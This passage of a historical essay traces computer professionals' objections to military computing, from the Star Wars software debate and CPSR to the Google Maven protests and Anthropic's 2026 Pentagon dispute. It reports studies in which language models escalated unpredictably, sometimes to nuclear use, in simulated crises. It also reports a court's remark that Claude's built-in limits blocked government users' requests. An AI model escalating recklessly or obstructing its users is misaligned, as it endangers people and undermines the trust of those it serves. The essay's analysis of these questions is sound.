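The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave the defenders' most serious answer. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem". But the group thought the Pentagon could make the software manageable by changing the rest of the design. If groups of weapons worked with little coordination, each program would be simpler, one failure would not bring down the whole system, and engineers could estimate the full system's performance by testing small parts.

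The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), an advocate's account, gives the group's preliminary estimate that a system with no coordination would need only 20% more weapons to match a perfectly coordinated one, because some weapons would waste shots on the same target.

Borning replied in his 1987 article, citing Parnas, that a station fighting alone must do everything the whole system was meant to do, so its program would still be complex and untested in battle. The stations would also not be fully separate, because they would need to share data to track warheads and pick out decoys, and the noise from one station destroying a warhead could confuse another's sensors. This answers the claim that small tests can stand in for a large one, but it is less effective against the claim that a divided system would fail more gradually, which may well be true.

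The Eastport group also said that early defences need not be "near-perfect" to be worth having, as long as they stopped enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. This is a good answer to a demand for perfection, but President Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas was judging the project by that aim. Borning pointed out that a country with a defence it could not trust would be unwise to give up its own missiles. The project's defenders had a plausible case for a more modest system, under which the nuclear threat would remain. Two of the group's members, Cohen and Seitz, complained in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that Parnas was "responding" to his own concerns, and said that proposing national policy had not been their job.

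An imperfect missile defence could also open fire by mistake. Borning thought this less serious in itself than firing a nuclear missile, but feared that it might lead to escalating alerts or offensive action. Cooper and other officials had told senators in 1984 that a computer might have to make the decision to fire. The Heritage Foundation insisted that a military commander would give the order, although its paper allowed only four or five minutes to destroy missiles in their boost phase. The director of the missile-defence programme suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. This would prevent accidents in peacetime but still allow them during a crisis, which Borning called "the worst possible time" for one.

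Jon Jacky, who covered the dispute for CPSR's newsletter, notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system. The argument was therefore never settled in combat. Parnas's letter and essays reached the White House. They appear in the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*, a list of papers from a staff member's files, but this is not evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

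### AI in nuclear command and control

Governments have been most willing to make promises about the decision to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the 2022 review nor the 2024 statement provides for inspection. The 2022 wording is broader than the 2024 wording, because "informing" a decision can include warning and advice. A government could keep the promise Biden and Xi made and still let AI produce everything its leader sees before deciding.

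Borning had already noticed that a warning system might mislead a person formally in control. In the 1980s military contractors were developing "data fusion", software to merge reports from many sensors into one picture, because people could no longer do it by hand in the time available. He warned that people would have less and less time to check the result. The officers in June 1980 knew something was wrong partly because their screens disagreed, and a program that reconciled the reports before anyone saw them could have hidden the disagreement.

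More accurate AI would help, though perhaps less than its users would expect. If it cut the false alerts in the invented example from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 day in 10,000, about 91% of alerts would still be false, and the officers on duty would have far less practice in doubting them. AI could also give people more time by analysing the data sooner, if commanders did not use the minutes saved to demand a faster launch.

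Experiments on language models are mainly relevant to the use of AI as an adviser. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. These results are a reason not to let such models make military decisions, and to be wary of their advice. But the models were playing games with no real deaths and no person to overrule them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a government with an AI adviser would go to war.

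Others may share CPSR's worries without having got them from CPSR. The Future of Life Institute makes much the same argument as Borning about short decision times, but it relies on the memoir of William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and mentions neither Borning nor CPSR. Perry had formed his view of launch on warning before CPSR had a name. In a 1981 article, Schaefer quoted him as saying that he could not discuss the policy "without breaking into tears". Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had written against launch on warning in 1969.

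## Computer professionals who refuse military work

Borning and Parnas gave technical reasons to distrust computers in nuclear systems. CPSR's members also believed that computer professionals had a duty to tell the public what computers cannot do, even against their own interest. That interest was large in the 1980s because the Pentagon was the main funder of American computer science.

Computer professionals could feel obliged to speak out about military work without feeling obliged to refuse it. In its general statement, CPSR deplored the use of its members' "knowledge and skills" for weapons that added to "our common peril", but it did not require them to share a political ideology. Ornstein had worked for years with Pentagon funding. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that this had concerned him, but that the ARPANET seemed "benign enough". He said he would have preferred a civilian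 science agency to pay for such research. A Boston group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, supported refusal more directly by helping people find jobs outside defence contracting.

### Moral and technical objections

CPSR's members admired Physicians for Social Responsibility because its doctors had taken a moral position on nuclear war while remaining professionals. It was less obvious how programmers could do the same. Finn and DuPont report that by August 1982, people in the new group were discussing what made the physicians effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends.

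They separated private discussion from public statements. In the first newsletter, Suchman and her co-director John Larson described local meetings as a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members would comment on the role of computers in nuclear weapons. This made sense, since a programmer's opinion deserves extra weight on whether a huge program will work the first time, but not on whether nuclear deterrence is wrong. But a purely technical objection no longer applies once engineers solve the problem, and a member who thought the weapons immoral would still have wanted to object.

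CPSR also published guidelines that made education its main work. As a non-profit organisation, it could not propose or lobby for particular laws.

### What members risked

Ornstein recalled in his Computer History Museum interview that sending his message round PARC in 1981 "took some nerve". Some colleagues replied that he had no business discussing such things at work, and others told him that the country had to be strong. The second objection was serious, and CPSR's technical case did not refute it, because someone could accept everything CPSR wrote about faulty computers and still believe that more weapons would deter the Soviet Union.

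PARC's managers neither supported nor threatened the activists. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because so much research depended on military funds. The dispute over Star Wars also caused what Ornstein calls "rifts between colleagues". People employed by defence contractors had more to lose, and those who joined another Silicon Valley group, the Technology and Society Committee, risked their security clearances. Most of CPSR's members had secure jobs and a good deal of intellectual freedom, so they could speak more safely than many others in the industry.

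### Civil liberties and decline

CPSR peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters, then fell to 2,100 members by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Ornstein thought that the opening of the Berlin Wall had undone the organisation, because the threat no longer felt immediate. He also wondered whether copying the physicians' chapters had been a mistake. Doctors are everywhere, but computer researchers were concentrated around Boston, the San Francisco Bay and a few other places, and he could not think who would run a chapter in Montana.

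Grants from foundations had dried up too. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new organisation that defended civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on that subject. It was the largest donation CPSR had received, and Finn and DuPont think it probably saved the group from financial collapse.

CPSR took up civil liberties in the mid-1980s almost by accident. Ornstein and Gary Chapman, the executive director, wanted more variety in the newsletter, and people were sending them good articles on the topic. By 1991 Ornstein thought the emphasis was a mistake. He could see no way to argue that CPSR's "expertise qualifies it to comment" on most of the underlying problems. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former CPSR president, pointed out that lawyers were producing most of the work and suggested splitting the organisation in two.

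Ornstein's objection followed from his stated reason for founding CPSR. If the public should listen to computer professionals because of their expertise, then those professionals should speak only on subjects they know. He had not always followed this rule himself, since the 1984 critique ended by calling for a political solution to the nuclear confrontation. As part of the new work, CPSR's Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, lobbied officials with some success, but early members felt adrift in an organisation that now depended on lawyers and lobbyists.

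The Public Sphere Project's notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, gives another reason for the decline: people had stopped joining participatory membership organisations of any kind. It describes CPSR's original concern with AI in battle management as "probably still pertinent", and cheap drones as definitely so.

### Why CPSR was not a union

CPSR tried to persuade the public, other professionals and eventually officials, but it did not bargain with employers or threaten to stop work. Finn and DuPont believe that presenting its activism as a moral choice rather than labour action helped protect members from retaliation. It also left them with little leverage, because DARPA could ignore an article in the *Bulletin* far more easily than a strike by the people writing its programs.

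Computer People for Peace, an older group founded in New York in 1968, had tried to organise such a strike. It grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War and also campaigned against corporate racism and unemployment caused by automation. It never had more than about 200 members. In an interview on the history website Bunk, one of its organisers recalls the hope that a union of mainframe programmers and operators "could shut down everything". The organisers made progress only at New York University and one city agency. Few computer workers saw the need for a union, because they were well paid and thought of themselves as professionals. CPSR later drew its authority from this professional status.

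The group broke up in 1974. Winograd had been a member, and Finn and DuPont describe it as an early influence on some of the people in CPSR. CPSR therefore inherited part of its tradition of protest from the group.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google's employees combined a moral protest with pressure on their employer. Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to pick out objects of interest in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*, and the number later passed 4,000. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build technology for warfare. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) quotes their statement that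 the company "should not be in the business of war".

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting. But the employees had leverage that CPSR had lacked. Google needed engineers who could easily find work elsewhere, the signatories warned that the contract would make it harder to recruit them, and some employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI weapons. *An open letter to tell Google* (2018), written by a supporter of the protest, noted that Google also said it would keep working with the military. The employees had won most of what they asked for on Maven and part of the policy they wanted.

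The gains did not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Because the pledge was only company policy, Google's managers could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

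Microsoft's employees were less successful when they urged the company in 2018 to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. They too could threaten to leave, but Microsoft kept bidding and won the contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled it two years later, after a long legal fight with Amazon that was unrelated to the protest.

Several CPSR veterans publicly supported the Google employees. Suchman co-wrote a letter from academics, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and she is the first signatory listed on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Winograd and Eric Roberts, another former president of CPSR, also signed the open letter, as did Ornstein, then 87, who listed himself as a retired computer scientist. It had 1,179 signatures by late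 June.

In a 2018 letter, academics asked Google to leave Maven, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons. Ornstein and his colleagues had worried in 1984 about machines that were not reliable enough. The academics argued that a machine with a good record could also be dangerous, because commanders who came to see the image recognition as reliable would be tempted to reduce human review.

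These signatures are good evidence that CPSR's founders recognised their own cause in the protest, but not that they inspired it. The founders signed after thousands of employees had acted, and neither the employees' letter nor the academics' mentions CPSR. An organiser may still have learned from CPSR, but only that person's own testimony could establish this.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the largest dispute of 2026, the management of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set limits on the company's military work. Anthropic was willing to do such work and had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new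 name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", that on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and that on 26 February it refused.

Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon already used Claude and would have to replace it, but the Pentagon had more. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

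Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of its supplies. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November the exclusion still stood, and Anthropic had kept its two prohibitions. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

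### The case against refusal

One objection to refusing military work is that nobody elected the engineers. The Washington judges put this most clearly when they accepted that there were competing risks but wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them. They were ruling on a company's contract, but the principle applies equally to an engineer who thinks she knows better than the government.

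That is a strong argument against a veto, but CPSR had no veto. Its members gave advice, which officials were free to reject. An engineer who declines a job likewise leaves the government free to hire someone else. Anthropic's position was more complicated because it built some of its limits into a product the military was already using. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract ruled out Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Commanders have more reason to complain when a tool stops working during an operation than when they never had it.

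The government's right to choose a policy does not oblige every supplier to help carry it out. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon can answer that it only declined to buy something it could not fully use. That answer would be stronger if the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, as Judge Lin said it could.

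One objection to refusal is that it helps rivals. When Google dropped its pledge in 2025, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The Microsoft employees had already answered a domestic version of this argument. *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, in Scientific American, quotes them as saying that if another company picked up the contract, they would ask its workers to refuse too, because "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position".

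That could work among American companies, whose employees can read each other's letters and change jobs. It does little about a Chinese military laboratory, whose staff cannot safely organise a protest. The employees must therefore also argue that the particular system would do more harm than good even if a rival had one. This may well be true of an unreliable weapon, but it is much harder to show for software that helps analysts sort through drone footage. Maven's survival also suggests that Google's departure did little to stop the technology.

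**Technical authority can disguise politics.** Finn and DuPont, who mostly admire CPSR, argue that its members presented themselves as "professionals who know best" and so prepared the way for politics run by experts. Someone who heard only that missile-defence software would be unreliable might not have realised that the speaker also wanted nuclear disarmament.

CPSR was open about its politics and deplored the weapons in its general statement. A biased speaker can still be right about software, and Parnas, who did not object to weapons in general, reached much the same conclusion about the missile shield. But CPSR would have been easier to trust if its speakers had always told audiences which of their objections better engineering could remove.

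Finn and DuPont also point out that CPSR defined responsible computing as an elite and overlooked other workers in the industry. Silicon Valley's chip factories employed many immigrant women, who worked with toxic chemicals and put up with racist and sexist abuse. When unions tried to organise the plants in the 1970s and early 1980s, the companies fired organisers. To these workers, responsible computing would have meant safe conditions and clean water as well as an end to the arms race.

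The criticism is fair for CPSR's first years. Later the group also campaigned for safer workplaces and successfully lobbied for SEMATECH, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, to consult labour unions and environmental organisations. That work drew on factory workers' knowledge of what the chemicals did to them, which a computer science degree did not provide.
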